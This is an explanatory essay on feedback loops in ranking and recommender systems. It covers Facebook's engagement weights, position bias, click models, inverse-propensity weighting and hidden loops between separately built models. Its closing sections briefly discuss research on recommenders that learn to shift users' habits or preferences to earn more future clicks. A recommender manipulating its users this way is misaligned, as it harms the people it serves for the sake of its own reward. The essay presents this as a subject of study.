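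Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report Facebook's internal point values in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or message was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Large weights on rare actions can be reasonable, as in Twitter's formula, but comments were not rare on every post. A BuzzFeed article titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. If all had counted as significant, at 30 points each, they would have earned 480,000 points before multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes.

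The change did part of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. People spent less time on the platform, as the company had predicted. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers and political parties adapted to the new ranking. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

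These accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. Outside measurements can't isolate the cause either. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics and that angry reactions dominated many pages, but Nieman Lab noted that such content might have risen anyway. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes a researcher from a separate study comparing Republican and Democratic party groups on Facebook, who said that "without the actual algorithm we cannot say what caused the change".

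The internal documents are good evidence that comments and reshares were weighted too heavily from the start. Complaints appeared within months, and Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weighting of reshared material amplified angry voices. The evidence that these components strengthened themselves is only partial. Publishers' adaptation would supply half of a loop. The points favour posts that provoke comments, so publishers make more such posts and comments increase. As some posts become much better than others at drawing comments, the same 30 points also determine more of the ranking, so the effective weight of comments rises while the written weight stays the same. This is plausible, but the documents that Hagey and Horwitz describe contain no measurement of it. Nor do they show that Facebook raised the points in response to its gains.

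They do show how relying on MSI made that reliance harder to reduce. Facebook's staff had identified a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which favoured posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced it for civic and health information, which helped limit false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But her memo of the meeting said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A proposal to rely less on MSI thus had to pass a test based on MSI. This is closer to lock-in than to runaway, because MSI could keep its weight without gaining more.

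Facebook later reduced some of these weights. Gizmodo's list of leaked documents includes a launch notice for a change that reduced the impact of angry reactions on ranking. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), which analysed 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations, concludes that later changes to the feed substantially reduced the visibility of news, until Facebook ended that policy in January 2025. Reactions to non-news pages did not fall in parallel. Managers could override any reinforcement that existed once they prioritised something other than engagement.

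Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out how a platform could set such weights when publishers respond to them. They consider how well an action indicates that a user values the content, how hard it is for publishers to manipulate, and how accurately the platform can predict it. The best weights for users favour actions that indicate value and are easy to predict, while the best weights for publishers also take account of resistance to manipulation, because publishers compete to provoke easily manipulated actions that carry weight. Milli and colleagues applied the method to data on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. Their weights for users delivered more value than weights that ignored prediction error, and also reduced misinformation, although the method did not directly target it.

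## The view that the loop is an error in estimating clicks

Weights like these multiply predictions, so even well-chosen weights give bad rankings when the predictions are wrong. One view is that self-reinforcing loops come entirely from wrong predictions, because the system attributes clicks caused by an ad's prominence to the ad's appeal. On this view, a correct estimate of cause and effect would remove the error.

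The font-size model strongly supports this view. Suppose the module responds to q, the CTR a headline would have at 12 points, instead of its current CTR. With b = 3 and an appeal 10% above the reference, the module sets the headline at 12 × 1.1³ = 16.0 points. The headline stays at that size in the next round because q does not change. Under the original rule, it reached 122.5 points in the fourth round. Large type still brings extra clicks, but they no longer change the estimate, so the loop gain is zero for any value of b.

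Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, make the general claim that a recommender "does not suffer from feedback loops if it reasons about causal quantities". Causal quantities here are how users would respond if an intervention showed them an item, regardless of what their earlier clicks had led the system to show. In their example, a system happens to recommend a drama to two film viewers, and both rate it highly. It keeps recommending dramas to both and never learns that one also likes horror and the other science fiction. Their remedy weights each past rating in training using the probabilities with which the system chose its recommendations. It outperformed earlier corrections, though only in simulations.

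### Position bias and the examination hypothesis

To separate appeal from placement, researchers usually start from the examination hypothesis: a user clicks an item only if they see it and find it relevant. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, a study at the online retailer Zalando, write it as:

P(click at position k) = P(seen at position k) × P(relevant)

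This assumes that, at a given position, an item's relevance doesn't affect whether the user sees it. Position bias is then the chance that a user sees an item at position k. In a common model, it is proportional to k^(−β). With β = 1, users see the fourth item a quarter as often as the first.

The effect can be large. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* reports that users of one search engine clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when it was moved to first or second place. Part of the reason may be that users trust a search engine to put the best result first. If so, position also affects how relevant a result seems, which the formula above does not allow for.

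Type size fits into the same framework. *Incorporating Vision Bias into Click Models for Image-oriented Search Engine* (2021) models the chance of seeing an item as depending on its visual features as well as its position, so large size or bright colours can make up for a poor position. In *On the Impact of Outlier Bias on User Clicks*, Sarvi and colleagues (2023) kept a product at rank 4, changed only its neighbours, and found that it received more clicks when it stood out from them. The closest search-engine experiment to the font-size example may be *Beyond position bias* (2010), a study by Google researchers. According to the blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), they used A/B tests to measure how bold terms in a result's title and summary affect its CTR.

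Software agents that browse the web for people also respond to size. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), enlarging an item's card from 0.8 to 1.5 times its standard size raised the agents' click rate by 20%. Font style and text colour had no consistent effect.

### Bottou's click-curve example

A slightly wrong estimate of position bias can be enough to cause lock-in. Bottou (2015), in *Two big challenges in machine learning*, considers a common click model:

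click probability = F(position) × G(item)

F is the click curve, which describes the effect of position, and G is the item's "clickability". The model is convenient because an engine can sort items by G and fill the page from the best position down. But suppose the true click curve differs between two contexts, C1 and C2, such as two kinds of query:

| Context | True F, top | True F, bottom | G of better item | G of weaker item |
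|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| C2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The engine fits a single curve to both contexts. Bottou says only that it lies between the true ones, so take 0.7 for the top position and 0.3 for the bottom. At each retraining, the engine estimates an item's G by dividing its latest CTR by the assumed F. The results depend on which item was on top:

| Context | Item on top | Estimated G, better item | Estimated G, weaker item | Clicks per page | Next order |
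|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | weaker | 0.080 | 0.114 | 0.104 | same |
| C1 | better | 0.137 | 0.067 | 0.116 | same |
| C2 | better | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.112 | swapped |
| C2 | weaker | 0.160 | 0.086 | 0.108 | swapped |

In C1, position affects clicks more than the engine corrects for. If the weaker item starts on top, its CTR is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, which the engine divides by 0.7 to get 0.114. The better item's CTR at the bottom is 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, which the engine divides by 0.3 to get 0.080. The weaker item therefore keeps the top position, and the page gets about 10% fewer clicks than it would with the better item on top.

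In C2, the engine overestimates the effect of position on clicks. It therefore overrates whichever item is at the bottom, so the items swap places at every retraining. This reduces clicks by less than 2% on average.

The font-size model responds to errors in the same two ways. To recover q from a headline's current CTR, the module needs a, the exponent for readers' response to size. If it uses an estimate â, the loop gain becomes b(a − â). With b = 3 and a true exponent of 0.5, an estimate of 0.4 leaves a gain of 0.3, and the headline with 10% more appeal settles at about 18 points instead of 16. An estimate of 1.0 gives a gain of −1.5, and the headline goes from 12 points to 16.0, 10.4, 19.8 and 7.5, with each swing larger than the last. A correction can therefore stop a runaway without being exact, but one that is much too strong creates a new instability.

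### Why ordinary logs may not reveal the click curve

Engineers could avoid these errors if they knew the true effect of position, but they may not be able to work it out from the system's own records. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when a widely used type of model can separate the effect of position from the effect of the item. The model adds a score for the position to a score for the item and converts the sum into a click probability. If each item only ever appears in one position, raising that position's score and lowering the scores of all its items by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of such data could show which scores are right.

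An item that appears in two positions links the scores of those positions. Not every item has to move, as long as those that move connect all the positions in a chain. Similar items in different positions can also provide these links if the model assumes that similar items have similar appeal.

A font-size loop that has settled fails this test because each headline then has only one size. While a headline is still growing, it passes through several sizes, which would reveal *a* if the headline's appeal stayed constant, but that is doubtful for news.

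Comparing items across positions can mislead when the items were not placed at random, and Chartbeat's comparison of link sizes could mislead in the same way. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a study of a platform for short-term jobs, found that users were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark an item as a favourite at position 16 than at position 1. The researchers do not call this the effect of position, because the platform had not ordered the items at random.

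Bottou, in *Learning to Interact*, gives an example in which the comparison gets even the direction of the effect wrong. A program highlights some of its suggestions in red, and a bug makes it do so more often for people who like suggestions. Red slightly reduces the click rate in both groups, from 33.3% to 32% among those people and from 10% to 9.3% among everyone else. The overall rate is still higher with red, at 15% against 12%, because people who like suggestions are shown red ones more often.

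Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in Bing's records. The second ad on a page had a CTR of 7.5% when the ad above it had a high predicted CTR, and 6.2% otherwise. When they split the pages by the second ad's own predicted CTR, the relationship was reversed in both halves. They suspect that searches by people who want to buy something bring more clicks to every ad on the page.

Even with enough movement between positions, a model that is too simple can give wrong estimates. Hager and colleagues proved that past rankings do not distort the estimates if the model can match users' true behaviour and the data allow it to separate the two effects. If the model can't match that behaviour, past rankings can amplify its errors. They confirmed this in simulations of a million user sessions, for instance by hiding some of the information used in the earlier ranking from the model. Bottou's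 example shows the same problem, because no single click curve fits both C1 and C2.

### Random exploration and inverse weighting

The most direct remedy is to put some items in random places. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine on a large scale to test four explanations of position bias. Companies also randomise some choices continuously. The system in *PinDCO* (2026) usually shows the highest-scoring version of an ad, but with a small probability it picks one of the others at random.

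Exploration does little good if engineers simply pool the results with the rest of the data. Suppose that in C1 the engine randomises the order on 10% of 1,000 pages, so that the weaker item is on top on 950 pages and the better one on 50. The weaker item collects 77 clicks from the 680 views implied by the assumed click curve, which gives an estimate of 0.113. The better item collects about 28 clicks from 320 implied views, an estimate of 0.086, so the weaker item still ranks first. The engine would have to randomise about 57% of its pages before the pooled data put the better item first.

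Inverse-propensity weighting makes a small amount of exploration go much further. The propensity of an arrangement is the probability with which the engine chooses it, and engineers divide each record by that probability:

1. The usual order had a probability of 0.95, so each of its pages gets a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05.
2. The reversed order had a probability of 0.05, so each of its pages gets a weight of 20.
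3. Both orders now count as 1,000 pages. The weaker item has 100 weighted clicks and the better one 120, each from 1,000 assumed views.

The estimates, 0.10 and 0.12, are correct. The assumed click curve is still wrong, but its errors at the two positions cancel once each item has spent the same weighted time in both. A related method does need the correct click curve. It divides each click by the chance that the user saw the item, so a click at the bottom in C1 counts as 1/0.2 = 5 clicks.

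Large weights make the estimates noisy. The 50 reversed pages in the example would get about six clicks in total, so one chance click could change the ranking. The estimates would need far more than 1,000 pages to be reliable.

Weighting also cannot recover information about choices that the engine never makes. In Bottou's earlier example, the later data contain no records of engagement rings shown for "cheap diamonds", so there is nothing to weight. In simulations by Hager and colleagues, weighting helped at every level of randomisation they tried, but not when the ranking was completely fixed.

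### What exploration costs

Researchers disagree about whether companies can afford enough exploration. In *Modeling and Simultaneously Removing Bias via Adversarial Neural Networks*, a study at Microsoft, Moore, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2018) write that exploration usually reduces revenue significantly, and they propose a method that doesn't need it. One part of their network predicts an ad's position from an internal description of the ad, and training changes the description until those predictions fail. In *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems*, Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025) also avoid estimating propensities. They use the variation in rank that a model of the ranking process doesn't explain. Both methods can correct for position among the ads in the logs, but neither has click data on ads that were never shown.

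Recent measurements suggest a smaller loss from exploration. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) uses past data to compare two ways of choosing between versions of an ad. Ranking the versions by the system's best estimates produced a gain of 9.51% over a baseline, and adding randomness in proportion to the system's uncertainty produced a gain of 8.14%, so exploration reduced the gain by 1.37 percentage points. This figure includes the full loss from exploration but none of the benefit, because in a replay of old data the system can't learn from what it chooses to show. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a live system that adjusts the number of ads for 90% of users and keeps the other 10% on fixed numbers for comparison. The reserved group had little effect on overall performance.

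The disagreement is partly about what to randomise. Moore and colleagues consider pairing ads with queries at random, which would fill many pages with irrelevant ads. Small random changes to the settings of a working system would show far fewer irrelevant ads, but they reveal less about ads the system would never choose. Exploration can also fail for reasons outside the ranking system, for example if another team's software displays the random items in small type.

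### Estimating what would have happened

Inverse weighting can also predict how a different version of a system would have performed on the same traffic. In an example from Bottou's *Learning to Interact*, the current system chose an action with probability 47%, and a proposed system would choose it with probability 35%, so engineers multiply the reward from that action by 35/47. The average of all rewards weighted this way estimates what the proposed system would have earned. Such estimates are called counterfactual because they describe something that did not happen.

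Bottou and colleagues tested the method in another Bing experiment, which varied only the mainline reserves. For each page, the engine multiplied the usual reserves by a random number, which was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. From five weeks of records covering 22 million pages, they estimated mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page at other reserve levels. The estimates closely matched the results measured on a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower. Compared with the unmodified system, the randomisation slightly increased the number of mainline ads but caused no significant change in clicks or revenue.

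The estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range the experiment had explored. Records from rarely explored settings get very large weights, so Bottou and colleagues discarded the records with the largest weights and calculated how much error this could add. They could then tell whether reducing the uncertainty of an estimate needed more data or wider exploration. They also deliberately assumed that users and advertisers would not react to the change. The method can predict the immediate effect of a new setting, but this test did not measure the slower loops through users' habits and advertisers' bids.

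Live A/B tests have a related weakness. Zheng and Zhao (2025) found in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, a study at the games company Roblox, that small tests of a new model often favour the existing one, because the new model works with user data that the existing model has shaped. A company may therefore reject a change that would have worked well after a full release.

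### Testing for a loop with small random changes

Engineers may not know whether their system contains a loop at all. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, describe a search engine that predicts whether a result is "newsy", partly from its CTR, and features the results that score highly, which raises their CTR. If engineers knew that this was the only route for feedback, they could switch it off and compare. In a large system with many connected models they may not know all the routes, so Wager and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on knowing them:

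1. The model makes its prediction as usual.
2. The engineers add a small random number to it before the rest of the system uses it.
3. In the next period, they record the model's new prediction for the same item.
4. They check whether the new predictions vary with the random numbers.

Nothing else in the system influences the random numbers, so any such relationship must come from feedback. In the simplest case, the slope of the relationship is the loop gain. The method can trace a curve when the strength of the feedback depends on the prediction.

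Their pilot used a classifier from a working search engine and about 100,000 historical records. They set aside half of the records to simulate five periods, adding artificial feedback that followed about half a dozen rules. The method recovered the shape of the feedback fairly well, even though the rules broke one of its mathematical assumptions. The pilot therefore shows that the method can find a loop of known strength, but not that the search engine had one.

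In the font-size model, engineers could randomly raise or lower the CTR that reaches the font module by 5%. At a gain of 1.5, the headline's next CTR would rise or fall by about 7.5%. If the typical CTR is 2%, it would take roughly 17,000 showings in each group to distinguish this effect from chance. Distinguishing a gain of 1.5 from a gain of 1 would take about nine times as many. A site's engineers could therefore detect a loop well before they knew whether it would run away.

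### Position-bias corrections in use

At Zalando, for example, Dzhoha and colleagues started with a product-ranking model that did not correct for position bias. They added a small, separate branch that receives only the product's position. During training, this branch can account for clicks that came from a good position, so the main model can learn about the product and the customer. When the model ranks products for customers, the branch receives the same default position for every product. The training data covered 250 million sessions by 71 million customers in 25 markets.

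The researchers had to limit how much the new branch could explain. In tests on past data, a loose limit reduced the popularity of the recommended products by 14.68%, but it also reduced a measure of relevance by 2.70%. This suggests that the model was attributing to the branch clicks that were due to the products themselves. The limit they chose reduced popularity by 4.34% without significantly changing relevance.

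Dzhoha and colleagues then ran an A/B test for several weeks. The average popularity of the top six products fell by 5.7%, and the number of products that receive the first 10% of interactions grew by 3.1%. Customer engagement and financial results did not change significantly. The correction spread attention more evenly, as expected if position had been reinforcing the lead of popular products, but there is no sign that the old ranking had been hiding much better ones. The researchers note that position bias may be too weak to affect relevance much, or that a correction may be only partly effective.

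LinkedIn uses a more flexible version. *Isotonic Layer* (Cheng and Tao, 2026) describes a model that, during training, learns a separate curve for each position to convert an item's relevance into a click probability. The curves can take different shapes but never fall as relevance rises. Engineers remove them before the model ranks items for users. Cheng and Tao report significant improvements in live tests and see it as an advantage that the method needs no randomised data. The method still requires the same or similar items to appear in different positions, the condition that Hager and colleagues identified.

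Google makes a comparable adjustment for advertisers. According to its help page *Expected clickthrough rate*, Google rates an ad's likely CTR without counting the effects of position or other things that affect prominence, such as extra links.

Zalando's model can ignore position when it ranks products because it only has to put them in order. An ad engine also has to predict how many clicks an ad will get in each position, and prominence does affect clicks. An engine that maximises clicks would therefore tend to use larger type even if its estimates were correct.

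## The view that the loop comes from joining separately built systems

In the font-size example, the loop can arise even if the headline predictor makes no mistakes. It predicts a headline's CTR at its current size, which is the right number for forecasting tomorrow's clicks. The font module enlarges the headlines that readers like, as its designers intended. The loop gain is the readers' response to size multiplied by the module's response to CTR, so neither program has a loop on its own. On this view, the fault lies in the connection, because someone took a number that was correct for one purpose and used it for another, and nobody was responsible for the combined result.

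Separate tests of the two programs may well find nothing wrong. Sculley and colleagues recommend checking live systems by comparing predicted clicks with the clicks that follow. The headline that settles at 14.5 points passes this check because its predicted and actual CTR are both 2.42%. A runaway loop would fail because every enlargement pushes the actual CTR above the latest prediction. At a gain of 1.5, a first prediction of 2.2% would be followed by an actual CTR of 2.54%.

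### Undeclared consumers and hidden loops

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. According to Sculley and colleagues, this happens easily when one team logs its predictions and engineers elsewhere, working to a deadline, use the most convenient signal they can find. Any change to the model then affects the other system too, and even an improvement can do damage.

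Suppose the headline predictor has always overestimated clicks by 20%, and the font team has set its reference to match. When the predictor's maintainers fix the error, every headline shrinks. With b = 1 and a = 0.5, the type is 17% smaller after one round and 31% smaller in the long run, because smaller type gets fewer clicks and so shrinks further.

The 2015 paper distinguishes direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own training data, as an ad engine does when it shows only the ads it rates highly. The engine's maintainers can at least study this loop within their own system. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. In the paper's example, one program selects the products on a page and another selects the reviews. Better product choices change how users click on the reviews. The review program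 learns from those clicks and changes its selection, which affects how users respond to the products. The programs need not exchange any data, so an engineer searching the code might find no link between them.

A hidden loop can connect rival companies. In the stock-market example, one firm's model reacts when the other's trades move a price, so a bug at one firm can change what the other buys. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a similar loop in housing, where algorithms that predict prices can influence the prices that later predictions depend on.

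Sculley and colleagues sum up the difficulty of managing such links as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The weight a model learns for each input depends on its other inputs, so changing one input can change the weights of all the others. Changes to training settings or data selection can have the same effect.

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in a vision system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and other models use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A better distance model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but one car detector's average precision fell from 39.9 to 38.8, even after retraining. The new distance model was more accurate at close range but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. Information flows in only one direction in this system,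 so the experiment shows that connecting models can cause harm, but not that it can create a loop.

### Bottou's two teams

Bottou illustrated the problem in 2015 with a story about two teams that work on the same website. The red team owns the code that selects recommendations, and the blue team owns the code that selects fonts and colours for the whole page.

1. The red team knows that it can learn only about items it shows, so it makes a small proportion of its recommendations at random.
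2. The blue team wants to emphasise what users will like. Its click model finds that some of the red team's recommendations are not very good, and its code shows them in a smaller font.
3. The red team analyses the clicks on its random recommendations, sees little room for improvement, and reduces exploration.
4. The red team tries new features, or inputs, in its own click model. Randomised tests show that each one makes performance worse, so the team concludes that it got the model right the first time.

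Most random recommendations are probably poor, but a few may be excellent. Suppose the usual items have a CTR of 2% in 12-point type, and one random item would get 2.4% at that size. If the blue team's code shows it in 6-point type, and readers respond to size as in the font model, its CTR will be 1.7%, and the red team will rank it below the usual items. This font loop hides good items, whereas the one in the headline example increases the font size. The new features may fail for the same reason if they lead the red team's model to choose unfamiliar items that the blue team's code then shows in small type.

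Each team's own tests look fine. The red team randomises its experiments properly, and the blue team is right that users rarely click these items. Inverse-propensity weighting would not help, because it would accurately estimate the item's CTR in 6-point type. A defender of the estimation view could rightly reply that the red team should have estimated the CTR at 12 points instead, but to do so the red team would have to know what the blue team's code was doing. The story is a teaching example, not a reported incident, but it shows how a sound experiment can mislead a team that controls only part of the page.

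Bottou argues that close supervision does not scale beyond a few teams. This answers the possible objection that the manager of the two teams should have paid more attention.

### Weak contracts

Bottou's broader explanation is that trained models offer "weak contracts". In software engineering, a contract is a promise about what a module will do with any input it accepts. A sorting routine will sort any list it accepts, so programmers can use it in new ways without reading its code. The maker of an image recogniser might promise an error rate below 1%, but that figure applies only to a particular test set. The guarantee no longer holds if a programmer uses the recogniser on very different pictures, and retraining on new data may not restore it.

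The problem is worse when the module is a learning algorithm that continues to train. Its output depends on its training data, which depend on every other module in the system. The blue team's choice of fonts changes what the red team's module learns, even though the blue team never edits the red team's code.

Bottou suggests looking for stronger contracts, for example by measuring how many cases a model can handle reliably instead of its average accuracy. Some existing methods let a classifier withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. A click model built this way could withhold a rating for an item that users had seen only in small type, but only if type size were one of its inputs.

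### Connected models at YouTube and Pinterest

Some large websites connect their models deliberately. *Lightweight Ranking Heads* (Girija, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube's ranking models predict several kinds of user response, including clicks, and how later models train on the logged predictions. The later models are declared consumers of these predictions, but adding a new prediction is still slow. Engineers may need weeks to collect enough data to train the later models. Dozens of experimental ranking models may also have to add the prediction before launch, which can delay an improvement by months.

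YouTube's engineers now define small extra predictors in one central configuration, and all the ranking models add them from there. Training an extra predictor can't change the layers it shares with the existing predictors. The engineers also monitor the predictors' quality across all the models and can set default values for missing predictions. This setup has cut the experimental cycle from several weeks to days. Viewers' responses to the recommended videos still become training data for the ranking models, so the connection through viewers remains.

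Pinterest has a system that resembles the font module more closely. One model ranks ads while another, described in *PinDCO*, chooses which version of each ad to show. The versions have the same width but different heights. A taller one may attract more clicks, but it also takes attention from other content and pushes it down the page. Pinterest's engineers therefore multiply each version's score by

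1 − tanh(k(h − 1)), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here h is the version's height relative to the original ad, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Tanh starts at zero and levels off at one. If k were 0.5, a version 50% taller than the original would keep about 76% of its score, so it would need a pre-penalty score at least 32% higher than the original's to beat it. In live tests the whole system raised the CTR of ads by 3.09%, and measures of engagement across the page were also positive. The penalty makes extra height less rewarding, much as a lower b does in the font model, but the engineers had to notice the side effect before they could correct it.

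### Access controls, separate data and better logs

Sculley and colleagues suggest access restrictions or formal service agreements to prevent undeclared consumers. In the headline example, the font team would then have to ask the predictor's maintainers for the predictions, and the maintainers might notice the loop or supply a CTR adjusted to 12-point type instead. In the two-team story, access controls would not prevent the loop if the blue team trained its click model on users' clicks and never read the red team's predictions.

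The 2015 paper also suggests keeping some data free of a model's influence. A news site could set every headline in 12-point type on 1% of page views and train its predictor only on those. Similarly, the blue team could agree to leave random recommendations at the normal size. This would break either loop if every other system affecting clicks also left those items alone.

Keeping data separate is harder when several versions of a recommender learn from the same pool. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines an experiment in which a large recommender promoted recent content in some countries but not others. In the countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content rose more where users had more in common with users in the countries with it. The researchers think data from the countries with the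 promotion influenced recommendations in the others, although the evidence is a correlation. Training each version only on its own data would prevent this, but each would have less to learn from, and the loss might be greater for one than the other.

Shared data can also make exploration seem less useful than it is. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analysed tests in which one algorithm explores and the other always picks the option that has done best so far. When the two share data, the second algorithm benefits from the first one's discoveries without exploring itself, so it can win the test even though it would perform worse if the company used it for everyone. They call exploration a "tragedy of the commons". To check for this, they propose increasing the apparent winner's share of traffic in stages. If overall performance falls, the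 test has probably favoured the wrong algorithm.

A system's behaviour can drift even when its training data are collected at random. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a model that decides when to trigger shopping content and is trained on data from a random 50/50 split. The triggering rate still fell slowly from month to month, though the researchers saw no harm to engagement.

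Better logs can prevent a different kind of error. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) presents a system that records each decision when a program makes it, along with the context and the probability of that choice. Many systems instead record what appeared on the page. On the MSN homepage, for example, editors sometimes lock a story in place. If the program chose a sports story with probability 0.9 and the editors replaced it with a political one, a log could pair the political story with the sports story's probability, and inverse weighting would then give a wrong answer.

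The red team's logs would have to describe the page as users saw it, so they would need to accurately record the font size that the blue team's code set as well as the red team's own choices.

### Building one system instead of several

If separate construction is the fault, engineers could model or optimise the parts together. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, describe an online advertising system in which one team predicts clicks and another predicts sales after a click, each using different information about the user. Each model ignores something that influenced which ads the combined system showed, so both can misjudge the ads' effects. A similar problem arises when separate models decide what to recommend and whether to show a recommendation at all. Merkov and colleagues propose fitting one model to both decisions,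 then deriving simpler rules that the separate parts can follow. For the ad-ranking and font-size teams, this would mean predicting clicks from the item and its font size together.

Netflix has gone further by using one model to build the whole homepage. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced a set of specialised models, including separate ones for rows and titles. In a live test, it raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24%, one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years, and reduced response time by 20%. The same approach could later set the display size of each row, so that one optimiser would control both content and prominence.

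Joint training is often impractical. Wu and colleagues point out that an outside supplier may control some of the models, that models may need retraining at different intervals, and that one model may feed thousands of others. A single model does not always perform better, either. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) cites conflicts between stages as a reason to replace them with one video recommender. But *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) notes that showing OneRec's own top choices increased time spent in the app by only 0.01% over the older multi-stage system. Adding a separate reward model to choose among its candidates increased it by 0.54%.

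A more fundamental objection is that a single optimiser could learn to exploit the loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) argues that a learning system may behave as if it had no incentive to change its own future data until a change in the training method reveals one. A font module that responds only to the current CTR does not optimise for next month's clicks. A joint system trained to maximise clicks over several months might learn to change readers' habits in ways that bring more clicks later.

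This could be hard to detect if the same model both designed the page and scored the result. *Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* (2026) reports an estimated 22.2% improvement in one score for pages of ads and ordinary content, but the estimate comes from the same scorer that the system used to arrange the pages. The paper distinguishes this estimate from an observed improvement.

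The reply is that engineers can optimise the parts jointly without rewarding long-term influence over users. When a system accounts for the effect of size on clicks, as in the corrected font model, nothing drives it to keep enlarging the type. Training it only on the immediate value of each page also removes the reward for shaping later data. Engineers can also limit how far its pages depart from familiar ones. Wang and colleagues do this in an experimental version of GenPage that learns from a model's predictions of users' responses. Those predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar pages, so without a limit the system might exploit their errors.

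## The view that the objective itself rewards the loop

Accurate estimates and a unified design don't change the system's goal. If a site measures success by clicks and larger type brings more clicks, enlarging the type is the right way to meet that goal, but the goal itself is wrong. On this view, improving other parts of the system only brings about the bad outcome sooner.

In the font model with a loop gain of 0.5, blind retraining, which reacts to the latest CTR without any estimate of what size does, settles at moderate sizes. Suppose engineers replace the module with an optimiser that has the true effect of size and picks whatever size brings the most clicks, up to 36 points. Clicks rise with size throughout the range, so it goes straight to the cap for every headline:

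| CTR at 12 points | Blind retraining: size and CTR | Informed optimiser: size and CTR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 9.7 points, 1.62% | 36 points, 3.12% |
| 2.2% | 14.5 points, 2.42% | 36 points, 3.81% |
| 2.6% | 20.3 points, 3.38% | 36 points, 4.50% |

The site gains clicks in all three rows, but readers can no longer infer anything about the stories from their font size. A less accurate estimate would have done less damage, because an optimiser that wrongly estimated size to have no effect would have had no reason to change it from 12 points. The corrected module in the estimation view avoided this outcome only because its designers gave it a fixed rule for turning appeal into size instead of an objective of maximising clicks.

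A defender of the estimation view could answer that a full estimate would also count the clicks that neighbouring headlines lose and the readers who tire of large type. But this answer works only where those losses reduce clicks, because a reader who dislikes the page and keeps clicking does not lower the site's score on this objective.

At Bing, a more prominent ad format won on its results. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening the title line of ads by joining it to the first line of text below. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, more than six months passed before a developer tried the idea. It raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the result held up in repeated tests. The case shows that an objective that includes revenue can readily favour more noticeable ads, even without a faulty estimate or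 a loop. It is not evidence of harm, because key measures of user experience did not fall significantly.

### Drifting into a loop and seeking it

A system drifts into a loop when its actions change its future data but it would choose the same actions even if they didn't. It seeks the loop when it chooses actions partly to cause that change. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) test for this by comparing what a recommender learned to do with what it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Any difference means that the recommender exploits its influence.

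The blind font module and the informed optimiser in the table both only drift into the feedback loop. The informed optimiser enlarges type to get the next click, and would do so even if readers forgot the page immediately. An optimiser seeks the loop only if its reward depends on what happens after the next click.

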